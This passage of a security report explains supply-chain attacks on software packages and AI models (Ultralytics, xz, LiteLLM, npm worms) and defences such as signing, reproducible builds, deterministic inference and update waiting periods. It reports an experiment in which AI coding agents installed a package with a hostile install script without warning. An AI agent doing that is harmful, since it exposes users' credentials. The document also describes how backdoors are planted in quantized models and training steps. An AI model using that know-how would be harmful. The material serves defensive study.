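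In the second round, the attackers uploaded two more versions directly with an old PyPI token. The project had probably stopped needing this token when it adopted trusted publishing, but nobody had revoked it and the workflow could still read it. These versions had no attestations and no matching activity in the source repository.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 |
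| How the attackers published | Through the project's real workflow | Directly, with a leftover token |
| Attestation from the expected workflow | Yes | No |
| Would a check for that attestation have stopped it? | No | Yes |

Installers did not make that check at the time. PyPI expects such attacks to become less effective once tools record where a package's releases normally come from. Tools need that history because many packages normally have no attestation, so a missing one is suspicious only for a project that usually has one. If the approved version of a package came with an attestation, the retailer could itself require the next version to have one from the same repository and workflow.

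Even in the first round, the attestations helped PyPI's staff and outside researchers see that the package had come through the workflow, so they knew to look for malicious code in the source repository or the build. Without the attestations, they would also have had to consider a stolen token. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) reports that version 8.3.41 was available for about twelve hours and version 8.3.42 for one. PyPI had removed all four versions within a week of the first upload, so a seven-day waiting period would have protected a deployer from both rounds.

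### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA is the clearest example of a large publisher that signs its models. It has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, and the catalog marks them with a badge. The policy covers only NVIDIA's own publications, so a company that uses models from several sources will still have many unsigned models. IBM offers signatures for Granite models but calls the feature experimental.

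OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says that OMS has been integrated into Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, but then describes a prototype and an experiment, so the status of the integration is unclear. In the prototype, Kaggle signs each model during the upload, using the uploader's account as the identity. This is easy for publishers, but anyone who took over the account would get valid signatures automatically. If a site also let people register abandoned account names, as Hugging Face does, a stranger might be able to sign under the old owner's name. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, ideally when training ends, because an insider could alter the model before it is uploaded.

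Hugging Face does not appear to have announced OMS support for its own site. Publishers can still include an OMS bundle among a model's files, and users can check it with the signing tool, so the retailer's classifier could have a signature if its publisher chose to make one. Package registries have been faster to adopt signing, and Sigstore lists Homebrew, PyPI and Maven Central among those that adopted signed attestations between May 2024 and January 2025.

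Few systems check model signatures automatically. Kliukovkin wrote in July 2026 that publishers had begun signing models, but that users still had to enforce signature checks manually when loading them. Sigstore has an early version of a tool for Kubernetes, a system for running containers, that blocks a program from starting if the signature of the model it uses fails a check. If nobody has labeled the program for checking, the tool lets it start without a check.

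Kliukovkin found that computing the digests while downloading a 140-gigabyte model added less than 0.1% to the download time. Reading the files again afterwards to compute them raised the total from 37 minutes to 57. His design also prevents a model from starting if the signature is missing or the checking software crashes, since an attacker who controls the storage could otherwise delete the signature.

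### From single signatures to a chain

CoSAI describes three maturity levels for model signing. At Level 1, the publisher signs the finished files, which ties them to its identity. At Level 2, signatures also link a model to the models and other components it came from. At Level 3, signed statements describe the training process, the model's properties and its compliance with rules. The user's software then applies its own policy to those statements. NVIDIA's signatures in NGC fit Level 1.

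Level 2 is important for anyone who runs a modified copy of a signed model. People often quantize open-weight models, storing the weights less precisely to save memory. This changes the weight files, so the original signature no longer applies. As Liu and Tsai explain in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), the person who converts the model is usually not its original publisher. That person could insert a backdoor and sign the result. The signature would be valid and would identify who released the converted file, but it would not show that the file was a faithful conversion of the original.

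*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records that runs from the training data through the weights, the quantized copy and the deployment to each answer the model gives. Each record would contain the digest of the previous one. The proposal is one person's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), not an IETF standard. The March 2026 version expired on October 2.

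The retailer has no file to check for its hosted model, so it would be attracted to signed answers, each with a digest of the weights that supposedly produced it. But the provider would supply that digest, so the retailer would still have to trust the provider or rely on hardware attestation, in which the server's chips sign a record of the software they run.

For quantized models, the draft asks the converter to record how far each layer's weights differ from the original, so users can reject a file with unusually large errors. Liu and Tsai warn that a small, targeted change can pass this check. They recommend that the converter sign a record of all its inputs and settings, so someone else can repeat the conversion and compare the two files.

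## Reproducible builds: checking that an artifact matches its source

Liu and Tsai recommend repeating a conversion and comparing the two files, but this works only if repeating the conversion without tampering produces the same file, and often it doesn't. Software engineers have worked on the same problem for ordinary programs for more than a decade. A build turns source code into the files people install. By the usual definition, which Levsen (2026) gives in *reproduce.debian.net*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the result bit for bit.

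### Catching a tampered build machine

Suppose an attacker controls the machine that compiles one of the retailer's packages and adds malicious code during the build. As with Ultralytics, the source looks clean and the signed provenance is genuine. But if two other organizations compile the same source on their own machines and get matching digests that differ from the published file's, the published file is suspect, even if nobody has found the malicious code. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* calls a build verified once an independent party has reproduced it.

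Debian has a working system of this kind. Each official build produces a file that describes the build environment, including the versions of the compiler and other tools. A program called rebuilderd recreates that environment, builds the package again, and compares the result with the one Debian distributes. Levsen counts five or six rebuilderd installations that check Debian packages, and he asks others to run more so that users don't have to trust his.

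An attacker would have to tamper with every rebuilder in the same way to avoid a mismatch. A malicious compiler could do this by putting the same backdoor in every copy, since all the rebuilders install the same recorded compiler.

### Why honest builds differ

Most mismatches have ordinary causes. Levsen lists timestamps first, then build paths. The article *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026) describes several others and notes that a single unfixed cause is enough to make the whole build unreproducible.

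| Cause | What goes wrong | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | The build writes the current time into the file | Set `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, a variable that gives build tools a fixed date |
| File order | The disk lists files in no particular order, and the build packs them that way | Sort the list first |
| Build path | The compiler records the name of the folder it ran in | Use a standard folder, or replace the path |
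| Archive metadata | The archive keeps the builder's user number and file permissions | Set fixed values |
| Language and time-zone settings | Text encoding and dates vary | Use the same settings everywhere |
| Parallel work | Pieces finish in a different order each time | Sort the output |
| Compiler version | Another version generates different machine code | Record the exact version and install it |

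Developers can find these problems with tools such as disorderfs, which shuffles the order of files to test whether the order affects the build, and diffoscope, which compares two builds and shows where they differ. Russ Cox's team removed ten causes of variation from the Go programming language's toolchain, and since August 2023 the toolchain has been identical whatever computer builds it.

### How much software can be reproduced

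In May 2026, according to Levsen, rebuilders could reproduce 97.2% of the packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs in forky, Debian's next release, and 95.6% in trixie, the current stable release. They could reproduce only 82.7% of trixie's security updates, the packages a deployer most wants to install quickly, but that group is small and 15 of its source packages failed.

Debian also runs a stress test that deliberately varies the build environment. Reproducible Builds, the project that coordinates this work, reports a 95.4% reproducibility rate for forky in this test on the same type of computer. The test helps developers find bugs, but Gevers of Debian's release team points out that the important question for users is whether someone can reproduce the files they actually install.

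Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now keeps a new package out of the next release if rebuilders can't reproduce it. It also keeps out a new version of an existing package if rebuilders could reproduce an earlier version but can't reproduce the new one. Maintainers can ask for exceptions. Older packages that have never been reproducible can stay for now.

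Python packages are much further behind. Reproducible Builds (2026) summarizes a study by Jens Dietrich and colleagues of 12,180 popular releases on PyPI. They used two automatic rebuilding tools, and only 15.4% of one tool's rebuilds and 19.1% of the other's matched the published file byte for byte. The researchers also wrote a program that ignores differences it can show to be harmless. It accepted 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that had started from equivalent source code. This check is weaker than comparing digests because the user has to trust the rules for what counts as harmless.

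So a mismatch alone is weak evidence of tampering for most of the retailer's hundred packages. It is stronger evidence if the approved version of a package was reproducible and the new version isn't, and someone should then find out why before installing it. To catch such changes, the retailer could record each package's result in its manifest. If its container uses Debian, the command `debian-repro-status` lists the packages that rebuilders could not reproduce, which in Levsen's example were 60 out of 2,268.

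It helps to rebuild early. Another study in the same summary tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the app store F-Droid had already reproduced. Only 83% still built, and the rest failed mostly because something they depended on had disappeared. Of those that built, 94% were still identical.

### The xz backdoor

A rebuild shows that a package matches the source the builder used. In March 2024, a software engineer looking into slow logins found a backdoor in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of xz, a compression program whose library many Linux systems load. A rebuild would have missed it because the attacker, known only as Jia Tan, had become one of the project's maintainers and could publish official releases.

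The backdoor had two parts. Malka explains that the malicious code itself was in the public repository, hidden in test files. A compression program needs sample compressed files for its tests, and people can't read those. The code did nothing while it was in those files. The second part, a modified build script called `build-to-host.m4`, was in the release archive but not in the repository. When someone built xz from the archive, the script extracted the hidden code and put it into the xz library. On some systems the remote-login program ssh loads that library, and the code then took over a function that ssh uses to check keys.

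Linux distributions normally build from release archives. Two honest rebuilders who started from the xz archive would have produced identical files, both with the backdoor. Several other checks might have gone differently:

| Check | Result for xz |
|---|---|
| Verify the release's signature | Passes, because a real maintainer signed it |
| Rebuild from the release archive | Passes, because every copy has the backdoor |
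| Compare the archive with the repository | Shows the extra script, among many harmless extra files |
| Compare the script with the original it was copied from | Shows the changed lines |
| Build from the repository instead | Leaves the malicious code in the test files, inactive |

The third check is harder than it sounds. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025) explains that release archives usually contain many files that aren't in the repository, including code copied from other projects and the output of tools. The script in xz came from gnulib, a widely shared collection of such files, so its presence looked normal. The article's solution is to make the archive itself reproducible. The project publishes a recipe that creates the archive from the repository, and anyone can run it and compare the result with the released archive.

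Regenerating the tool output does not always remove a backdoor. Adrian, in *New supply-chain security tool*, notes that Debian regenerated those files when it built xz and still got the backdoor, because the modified script was one of the inputs. Another developer there argued that forcing an attacker to put the backdoor in the public repository would be a win. Adrian replied by attaching the modified script and asking whether readers could find the malicious part, and whether they would have found it without knowing something was there. A public change leaves a record and gives reviewers a chance to catch the backdoor, but somebody still has to read and understand the change.

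Even finding the right source to compare can be hard. According to Reproducible Builds, a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences studied 2,984 Python packages and found that version tags did not reliably identify the matching commit for 15% of them. The team's tool, VCAligner, searches for the commit whose files match the release. It reduced the number of commits an auditor would have to consider for those packages from over 10.3 million to under 65,000.

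Debian has also started checking an earlier step, whether its source archives match those the original projects published. According to a message on its developer list, *Re* (2026), about 8% of the source archives in Debian's development version could not be proven identical to the originals. Giraud reported on Debian's news feed that Lucas Nussbaum has since announced debaudit, a service that automates this comparison. Debaudit alone would not have caught the xz backdoor, because Debian's archive was identical to the one Jia Tan had published.

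### When the order of addition matters

With models there is another problem: the arithmetic can give different results each time. Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose a computer kept only three digits and had to add 1000, 4 and 4:

$$(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000 \qquad\qquad 1000 + (4 + 4) = 1010$$

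On the left, 1004 rounds to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. On the right, the two fours are added first to make 8, and 1008 rounds to 1010. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model adds up so many long lists of numbers that small differences are common.

A graphics processor (GPU) that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same bits every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He with Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) uses this to show that a popular explanation for why a model's answers vary is mostly wrong. The explanation attributes the variation to the GPU doing many additions at once, which finish in an unpredictable order.

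A customer who sends the same request twice can get different answers because the batch size, the number of requests the server handles together, changes with other customers' traffic. In a large batch, each of the GPU's cores can compute whole sums on its own, but in a small one some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and adds up the partial results. This groups the numbers differently, which changes the rounding.

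To see how much this matters, the researchers asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

They fixed this by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that do each operation on the GPU, to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For matrix multiplication, the new kernel divides up the work the same way for every batch, which reduces speed by about 20%. Attention, the step where the model relates each token to the earlier ones, was harder because its sums get longer as the text grows. The new attention kernel cuts each sum into pieces of a fixed size, so a sum of 1,000 terms becomes three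 pieces of 256 and one of 232, however many other requests there are.

With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels and 42 seconds with an improved attention kernel. Less than two weeks after the lab's article, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced support for the method in SGLang, a widely used program for running models.

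The retailer could use this for its fraud classifier if the serving software supports that type of model. It would record the exact scores for a set of test messages when it approves the model. If even the last digit of a score later changed, the retailer would know that something other than traffic caused the change, though it might just be new hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the type and number of GPUs can also change a model's answers, especially for reasoning models, where a tiny early difference can lead to a different chain of thought. The hosted model's provider chooses which kernels to use, so the retailer has to treat this variation as noise when it tests that model.

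### Conversions that anyone can repeat

Much of what happens to a model after training involves few long sums or none, and so should be easier to repeat exactly.

The simplest case is converting a model from one file format to another. The program copies each number, or rounds it by a fixed rule, without adding it to anything else, so the order in which it processes the numbers doesn't affect the result.

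Basic quantization is similar. A common method takes a block of weights, finds the largest absolute value, and divides by 127 to get a scale $s$. It then stores each weight $w$ as a whole number:

$$s = \frac{\max |w|}{127}, \qquad q = \text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{s}\right)$$

If the largest weight is 1.27, the scale is 0.01, and a weight of 0.304 becomes 30. The largest value is the same regardless of the order in which the program reads the weights. Some methods instead set the scale by running the model on sample text. To repeat those, the retailer would need the same text and batch size, and probably the same type of GPU.

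Merging an adapter falls in between. An adapter is a small set of extra weights from fine-tuning, often stored as two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$. Merging adds their scaled product to the original weights, giving $W' = W + cBA$, where $c$ is a fixed number. Each new weight requires a short sum, so two types of GPU could give results that differ in the last digit. Thinking Machines Lab's test of matrix multiplication suggests that the same GPU with the same software should give the same result each time.

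This gives the retailer a good way to check a quantized copy of its classifier. It downloads the original signed weights, runs the same version of the conversion program with the same settings, and compares digests. Unlike a limit on the size of the errors, this would reveal a small targeted change. The file might still differ for a harmless reason, such as a date in its header, so if the digests don't match, the retailer can compare the weights themselves. Before relying on this check, it should run the conversion twice on its own machine to confirm that the result is the same each time.

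### Repeating a training run

Training a model is much harder to repeat exactly than building software. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a rounding difference in one step affects all the later ones. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software, data order and random seed. Repeated runs on one type of GPU produced the same model, but the models differed between types.

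A client who pays another company to train a model may want to check that the company followed instructions. An auditor could repeat the training, but small differences between GPUs would produce different weights even if the trainer was honest. One proposed solution is for the trainer to calculate with extra digits and round after each layer, so that the rounding removes these differences.

Rounding alone fails when a value is near the halfway point. Imagine rounding to whole numbers. If the trainer's GPU gets 2.4999 and the auditor's gets 2.5001, one rounds to 2 and the other to 3. So the trainer also keeps a log of which way it rounded the values near a halfway point, and the auditor copies those choices. The full process works like this:

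1. The trainer trains the model, keeps the rounding log, and computes a digest of the weights at regular intervals. It combines the digests into a single root, in the same way as Sigstore's log.
2. If the client becomes suspicious, an auditor repeats the training with the same data, settings and rounding log, and computes its own root.
3. If the two roots match, the trainer followed the instructions.
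4. If they don't, the two sides work down through the digests to find the first interval where they disagree.
5. A judge who can't afford to repeat the whole training can repeat just that interval and see who is right.

The method is "optimistic" because nobody runs the compute-heavy check unless someone complains. The trainer and auditor got identical weights on every pair of the three GPU types, both for an image model with 23 million parameters and for fine-tuning GPT-2 (117 million). The trainer's work took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as normal, and the auditor's took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The rounding log for GPT-2 took up about 20 megabytes per step, or roughly 43 gigabytes for one pass through a text of 1.1 million tokens. Almost all of it was unnecessary, since the auditor needed only about 20 corrections per step.

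A dishonest trainer could try to cheat by choosing how to round the borderline values. Srivastava and colleagues think this would be hard to exploit, because every model the trainer could reach that way still comes from the correct data and settings, but they leave a full analysis for later.

### Fixing the order of addition instead

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), from the company Gensyn, describes a library called RepOps that makes every GPU add numbers in the same order, which removes the need for a rounding log. The client gives the same job to two or more companies. If their results differ, a referee finds the first training step where they disagree, then the first operation within that step, and recomputes only that operation. The client gets the correct result as long as one of the companies is honest, but has to pay for the work at least twice.

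Gensyn then used RepOps to train a complete language model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026, *OPEN-1B*). Training took about four weeks on 48 GPUs. Gensyn published the data, the code, a digest for every step and the weights for every hundredth step. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary PC or a Mac and check that it gives the same bits.

The library has to standardize rounding as well as the order of addition, because some processors round once when calculating $a \times b + c$ and others round twice. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so the library makes all the other hardware do the same. It calculates each random number from the seed and a position, because different processors otherwise produce different random numbers from the same seed. The training data also has to stay in the same order regardless of the number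 of GPUs.

All this made training about five times slower than with standard software. Arun and colleagues measured a slowdown of only about 60% on a single older GPU, so the slowdown seems to depend a lot on the hardware and on how well optimized the standard software is. OPEN-1B also scores lower than a similar model, OLMo 2 1B (25.4 against 31.9 on average), though it trained on a tenth as much text.

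No single volunteer could replay all 80,957 steps, so the plan is for many people to check a few each. How well this works depends on how many steps they cover in total. If an attacker had slipped undisclosed data into ten steps and auditors checked a random 1% of all steps, the auditors would have only about a one in ten chance of noticing. Ten steps could be enough to plant a backdoor, because Donaghy and colleagues cite research showing that one can take only a few examples. The auditors also all use Gensyn's library, so a flaw in it could affect every replay in the same way. Replaying the steps also wouldn't reveal poisoned examples in the published data, because the results would still match exactly.

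Other researchers are trying to reduce the resources that audits need. *ReplayAudit* (2026) covers fine-tuning by an outside company, which keeps sealed records of how the model's error and weights changed during training. The auditor uses these records to decide which parts to repeat. *Hawkeye* (2026) lets an auditor without the right GPU reproduce NVIDIA's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. A cryptographic proof would remove the need to repeat the training, but Arun and colleagues estimate that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself.

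The retailer can use some of this now if it hires a company to fine-tune its classifier. Because the retailer supplies the starting weights and the data, it could require the company to record the random seed, the software versions and regular digests of the weights, and to let an auditor repeat the job on the same type of GPU. With a downloaded model, the retailer is limited to what the publisher has released. Most publishers of open-weight models keep at least some of their training data private, so nobody else can repeat the training.

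## Deciding when to accept a new software package

A lock file keeps every build on the versions the retailer has approved. The retailer has to choose a new version to lock when someone finds a flaw in an approved one or when it needs a feature from a later release. Many projects put this off. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) estimates that about 155,000 Python repositories and 519,000 JavaScript repositories on GitHub pin exact versions with known vulnerabilities, counting only 20 packages for each language. Some of those repositories are probably abandoned.

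The retailer therefore needs a routine for accepting new versions. It can't rely on rebuilding most Python packages from source, and a valid signature doesn't rule out malicious code. Recent attacks give a good idea of what the routine has to catch.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program call many companies' models through one interface, so the machines that run it often hold keys for several providers. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces an attack on the package to Trivy, a security scanner that the project used in its automated builds and that attackers had already compromised. The attackers obtained a publishing token and uploaded version 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on March 24, 2026, and version 1.82.8 soon after. They bypassed the project's release process and left its source code on GitHub unchanged.

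In version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM, the malicious code ran only when a program imported the file that contained it. Version 1.82.8 added a file called `litellm_init.pth`. Simon Willison's *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (2026) explains that installing this version was enough to trigger the attack, because Python can run code from such a file whenever it starts. The code collected environment variables, login keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, encrypted them, and sent them to models.litellm.cloud, an address LiteLLM's developers did not own.

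According to Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys*, people noticed the malware because a mistake by the attackers made it keep starting new copies of itself until the machine crashed. The company FutureSearch was the first to report it to PyPI.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours 32 minutes, while LiteLLM's maintainers say about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure fits the download numbers better. People downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times, which over 40 minutes would be almost 3,000 a minute, but LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute in total. Over 2 hours 32 minutes, the rate is about 780 a minute. PyPI concludes that 40–50% of installations were fetching the newest version.

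| How a user installed LiteLLM that day | Result |
|---|---|
| From a lock file listing 1.82.6 or earlier | Safe |
| With the official container image, which pins its packages | Safe |
| From the source code on GitHub | Safe |
| With a rule to ignore releases less than three hours old | Safe |
| Without a fixed version, before the quarantine | Infected |
| Through another package that required LiteLLM without fixing its version | Infected, unless a lock file also covered LiteLLM |

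Three days later the attackers did the same to telnyx, a package for telephone services. It stayed available for 3 hours 42 minutes. PyPI's system automatically quarantined it because reports from trusted researchers carry extra weight.

### The npm worms

In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm by using each victim's credentials to infect the packages that victim maintained. A second version appeared on November 24. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counts 796 infected packages, with over 20 million weekly downloads in total. This version added a preinstall script to each package, which npm runs before installing the package. The script searched the machine for credentials and posted them in a public GitHub repository. If the script found an npm token, the worm could infect up to 100 of the token owner's packages and publish each one as a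 patch release, the smallest step in npm's version numbering.

Postman, which makes tools for software developers, ran an automated build that evening for a repository without a lock file. The build installed infected packages from another project, and the worm found an npm token among the build's secrets. Within fifteen minutes, the worm had published three infected versions of each of 17 Postman packages. Chehab says in *Root Cause Analysis* that the infected versions were available for about six hours, but according to his timeline, Postman removed 13 of the packages after about five hours and npm removed the other four after nearly eleven.

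At another software company, Trigger.dev, an engineer trying out a new project installed an infected package about 16 hours after the first ones appeared. The company never found out which package it was. Datadog saw new infected releases until 18:00 UTC, so the package might have been only two and a half hours old when the engineer installed it. The attacker had access to the engineer's GitHub account for 17 hours before doing anything visible.

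### A routine for ordinary updates

The retailer could handle an ordinary update in this order:

1. Ignore the release until it is a few days old.
2. Compare the new package with the approved version and with its public source.
3. Install it with install scripts blocked.
4. Try it in a disposable container that has no network connection and no real credentials.
5. Run the retailer's own tests, then add the new version and its digest to the lock file.

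Several installers can enforce the wait, through `--uploaded-prior-to` in pip, `--exclude-newer` in uv and `minimumReleaseAge` in pnpm. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* announces that Dependabot, GitHub's update bot, now waits three days by default before proposing an ordinary update. Dependabot's delay doesn't apply when a developer types an install command, as the engineer at Trigger.dev did, so the retailer should set a delay on developers' machines too.

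The retailer should also test its delay setting. Tanaka and colleagues found a project that had written `default: 4` in its Dependabot settings instead of `default-days: 4`, which produced no delay at all. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages* adds that some registries don't report upload times, so their packages need an exception. A release date also doesn't help when an attacker moves an old tag to new code, as happened with tj-actions. For scripts referenced by tag, the retailer has to pin the commit instead.

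If the retailer downloads packages from a mirror, waiting works only if the mirror also deletes what PyPI deletes. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) found more than 4,500 malicious packages on major PyPI mirrors.

### Comparing the package

Few people can read every changed line in a hundred packages, but a program can list the changes that matter most. In several recent attacks, the list would have been short:

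| Malicious release | What it added |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.8 | A `.pth` file, and code in `proxy_server.py` |
| npm packages infected in November 2025 | A preinstall script and two files |
| axios, a popular JavaScript package, in March 2026 | A dependency called `plain-crypto-js` |
| Cline 2.3.0 | One line that made the installer fetch openclaw |

So the retailer could have someone review any update that adds an install script, a dependency or a file that runs automatically.

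Comparing the package with its source would also have exposed LiteLLM 1.82.8, since the `.pth` file was not in the repository. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) reports the same kind of mismatch in a series of recent npm and PyPI attacks. *SoK* (2025) describes a test that flags "phantom files", which are files whose SHA-256 digests match no file in the repository. Builds create some phantom files legitimately, so one is most suspicious when the previous version had nothing like it. The test can't show that a package came from the linked source, and it would miss malicious code that the attacker had also added to the repository.

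The retailer can also compare how the publisher released the two versions. The pnpm installer has an optional rule that refuses a release with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier one had, such as a missing attestation. Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested this rule on 1,997 npm packages in *A Difference Without a Distinction*. The rule blocked 1.6% of installations of popular packages and 7.6% of recently updated ones, mostly because maintainers had published fixes for old versions by hand. Only 17.5% of the attacked packages in the data had earlier evidence to compare with. Of 17 malicious releases that the rule flagged, the attackers could have got 15 past it by using the access they already had to add evidence. The rule takes little effort to run, but the retailer shouldn't treat a pass as a sign of safety.

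### Installing it safely

Blocking install scripts would have stopped the November worm, because its code ran from a preinstall script. Version 10 of pnpm ignores these scripts unless the user allows them for a particular package, and npm has a setting that turns them all off. Trigger.dev turned them off after its infection and accepted that some packages would break.

In Python, the equivalent is to refuse source distributions, which can run code while they install, and accept only prebuilt packages called wheels. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* tracked 39,420 downloads of newly discovered malicious packages, and 95% of them were source distributions. But LiteLLM 1.82.8 came as a wheel and ran its malicious code the next time Python started, so refusing source distributions would not have stopped it.

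A trial installation can catch code that runs later. The retailer first downloads the files without running them, then copies them into the container. It installs the package there, starts Python, imports the package and runs its tests, while recording which processes start and which addresses they try to reach. LiteLLM 1.82.8 would probably have crashed the container. The retailer can allow install scripts during the trial because the container holds nothing to steal, but it should delete the container afterward. When the November worm found no usable credentials, it tried to erase the user's home folder.

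Malware can pass this trial by checking whether it is in a container or by waiting before it acts. The retailer should also keep credentials away from the builds that install packages, so there is less for a malicious package to steal. If a malicious version gets through, Datadog Security Labs advises treating every credential on the machine as stolen. Old lock files can then show which builds used that version.

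AI coding agents need the same restrictions, enforced from outside the agent. In an experiment from *Setup Complete*, agents encountered a package with a hostile install script on an untrusted registry. Claude Opus refused to install it from an external site but installed it from a local address. Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.5 installed it from both without a warning.

### Comparing waits of 0, 3 and 14 days

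If the retailer used every package in the table below and installed the newest versions once a day, at a random time, its chance of getting each malicious release would be the number of hours that release was available divided by 24.

| Malicious release | Time available | Chance of installing it with no wait |
|---|---|---|
| chalk and debug, September 2025 | About 2 hours | 8% |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | 11% |
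| axios, March 2026 | About 3 hours | 13% |
| telnyx, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | 15% |
| Nx, August 2025 | 4–5 hours | 19% |
| Postman's last four packages, November 2025 | Nearly 11 hours | 46% |
| Ultralytics 8.3.41, December 2024 | About 12 hours | 50% |

The figure for chalk and debug comes from GitHub, that for axios from Datadog Security Labs, and that for Nx from Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns*. The retailer should expect about 1.6 infections from these seven attacks if it doesn't wait, and none if it waits 3 days. Extending the wait to 14 days makes no difference.

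The table makes waiting look better than it is, because it can't include attacks that nobody has noticed. The xz backdoor was public for about five weeks, so all three waits would have let it in. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a package that stole Amazon cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024. Still, most known attacks on popular packages are short. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites a review by William Woodruff, who popularized waiting periods, in which eight of ten attacks lasted less than a week.

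Waiting also delays security fixes. The security firm VulnCheck had counted over 100,000 newly recorded vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025, according to *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026). Attackers exploit few of them. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts 495 vulnerabilities newly found to be exploited in the first half of the year, equal to 1.4% of the number published in that time. Some of the rest will be exploited later, so the final share may be higher.

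These figures allow a rough estimate of how much risk a delay adds. A ratio of 1.4% implies about 35,000 published vulnerabilities. Attackers were exploiting about 116 of the 495 by the day of publication, when even an immediate update would have been too late. About 200 were under attack within 31 days. Attackers therefore began exploiting roughly 84 during the first month, or 2.7 for each day of delay.

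| Wait | Expected infections from the seven attacks | xz backdoor | Vulnerabilities first exploited during the wait, out of 35,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 1.6 | Installed | 0 |
| 3 days | 0 | Installed | About 8 |
| 14 days | 0 | Installed | About 38 |

If researchers published 50 vulnerabilities a year in the retailer's packages, the yearly chance that attackers somewhere began exploiting one of them during the wait would be about 1% for a 3-day wait and about 5% for a 14-day wait. These estimates hold if new exploitation is spread evenly over the month. If it is concentrated in the first few days, the chance for a 3-day wait is higher.

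A vulnerability becomes dangerous mainly when it is published, because publication shows attackers where to look. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found that half of npm vulnerabilities were published about six years or more after the first vulnerable release, so most users had already been running the flawed code for a long time. Attackers are getting faster. Garrity reports that the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Google researchers quoted in *Google* (Greig, 2026) think attackers may be using AI to compare fixed and unfixed versions and work out how to exploit the flaw.

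Waiting three days before accepting ordinary updates seems a reasonable default. Waiting a week gives people more time to notice an attack over a holiday, with only a small extra downside. The evidence for waiting 14 days is weak. Both the three-day and one-week waits depend on having a faster way to install urgent fixes.

### Urgent security fixes

Dependabot and Renovate, another update bot, skip the waiting period for security updates by default. The retailer should skip it only when an independent vulnerability database lists both the flaw and the version that fixes it. Release notes aren't enough, since an attacker can describe a malicious release as a security fix.

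The retailer should then check whether its agent uses the vulnerable code, whether outsiders can reach it, and whether attackers are already exploiting it. CISA guidance cited by Garrity recommends fixing the riskiest flaws within three days. The comparison and trial installation take hours at most, so the retailer can keep both and skip only the wait. It should update only the affected package, preferably to the smallest release that contains the fix, so that there is less new code to review.

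The rule about weaker evidence could block a security fix. In Santos-Grueiro's test, it blocked 16 installations of popular packages, 14 of them because of one release, semver 6.3.1, a security fix that its maintainer had published by hand. Someone at the retailer needs the authority to override the rule after reading the changes. If attackers are exploiting a flaw before a fix exists, the retailer may have to switch off the affected feature, such as automatic refunds, and check whether anyone has already broken in.

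### If everyone waits

Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that waiting works only because other people install the release first and get hacked. If everyone waited three days, he argues, nobody would discover the problem in that time.

LiteLLM is good evidence for his view, since people noticed the malware when it crashed their machines. If every user had waited three days, the crashes would have started three days later. But some malware can be discovered without first harming a user. Postman's staff noticed unusual releases from their own account about three hours after the worm began publishing them. Automated scanners can examine a package as soon as it appears. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes one that checked 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days and, per day, found about 2.5 malicious packages and raised only two false alarms. Researchers can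 also run suspicious packages in isolated machines, and the retailer's own trial installations would help others detect malware if it reported what it found.

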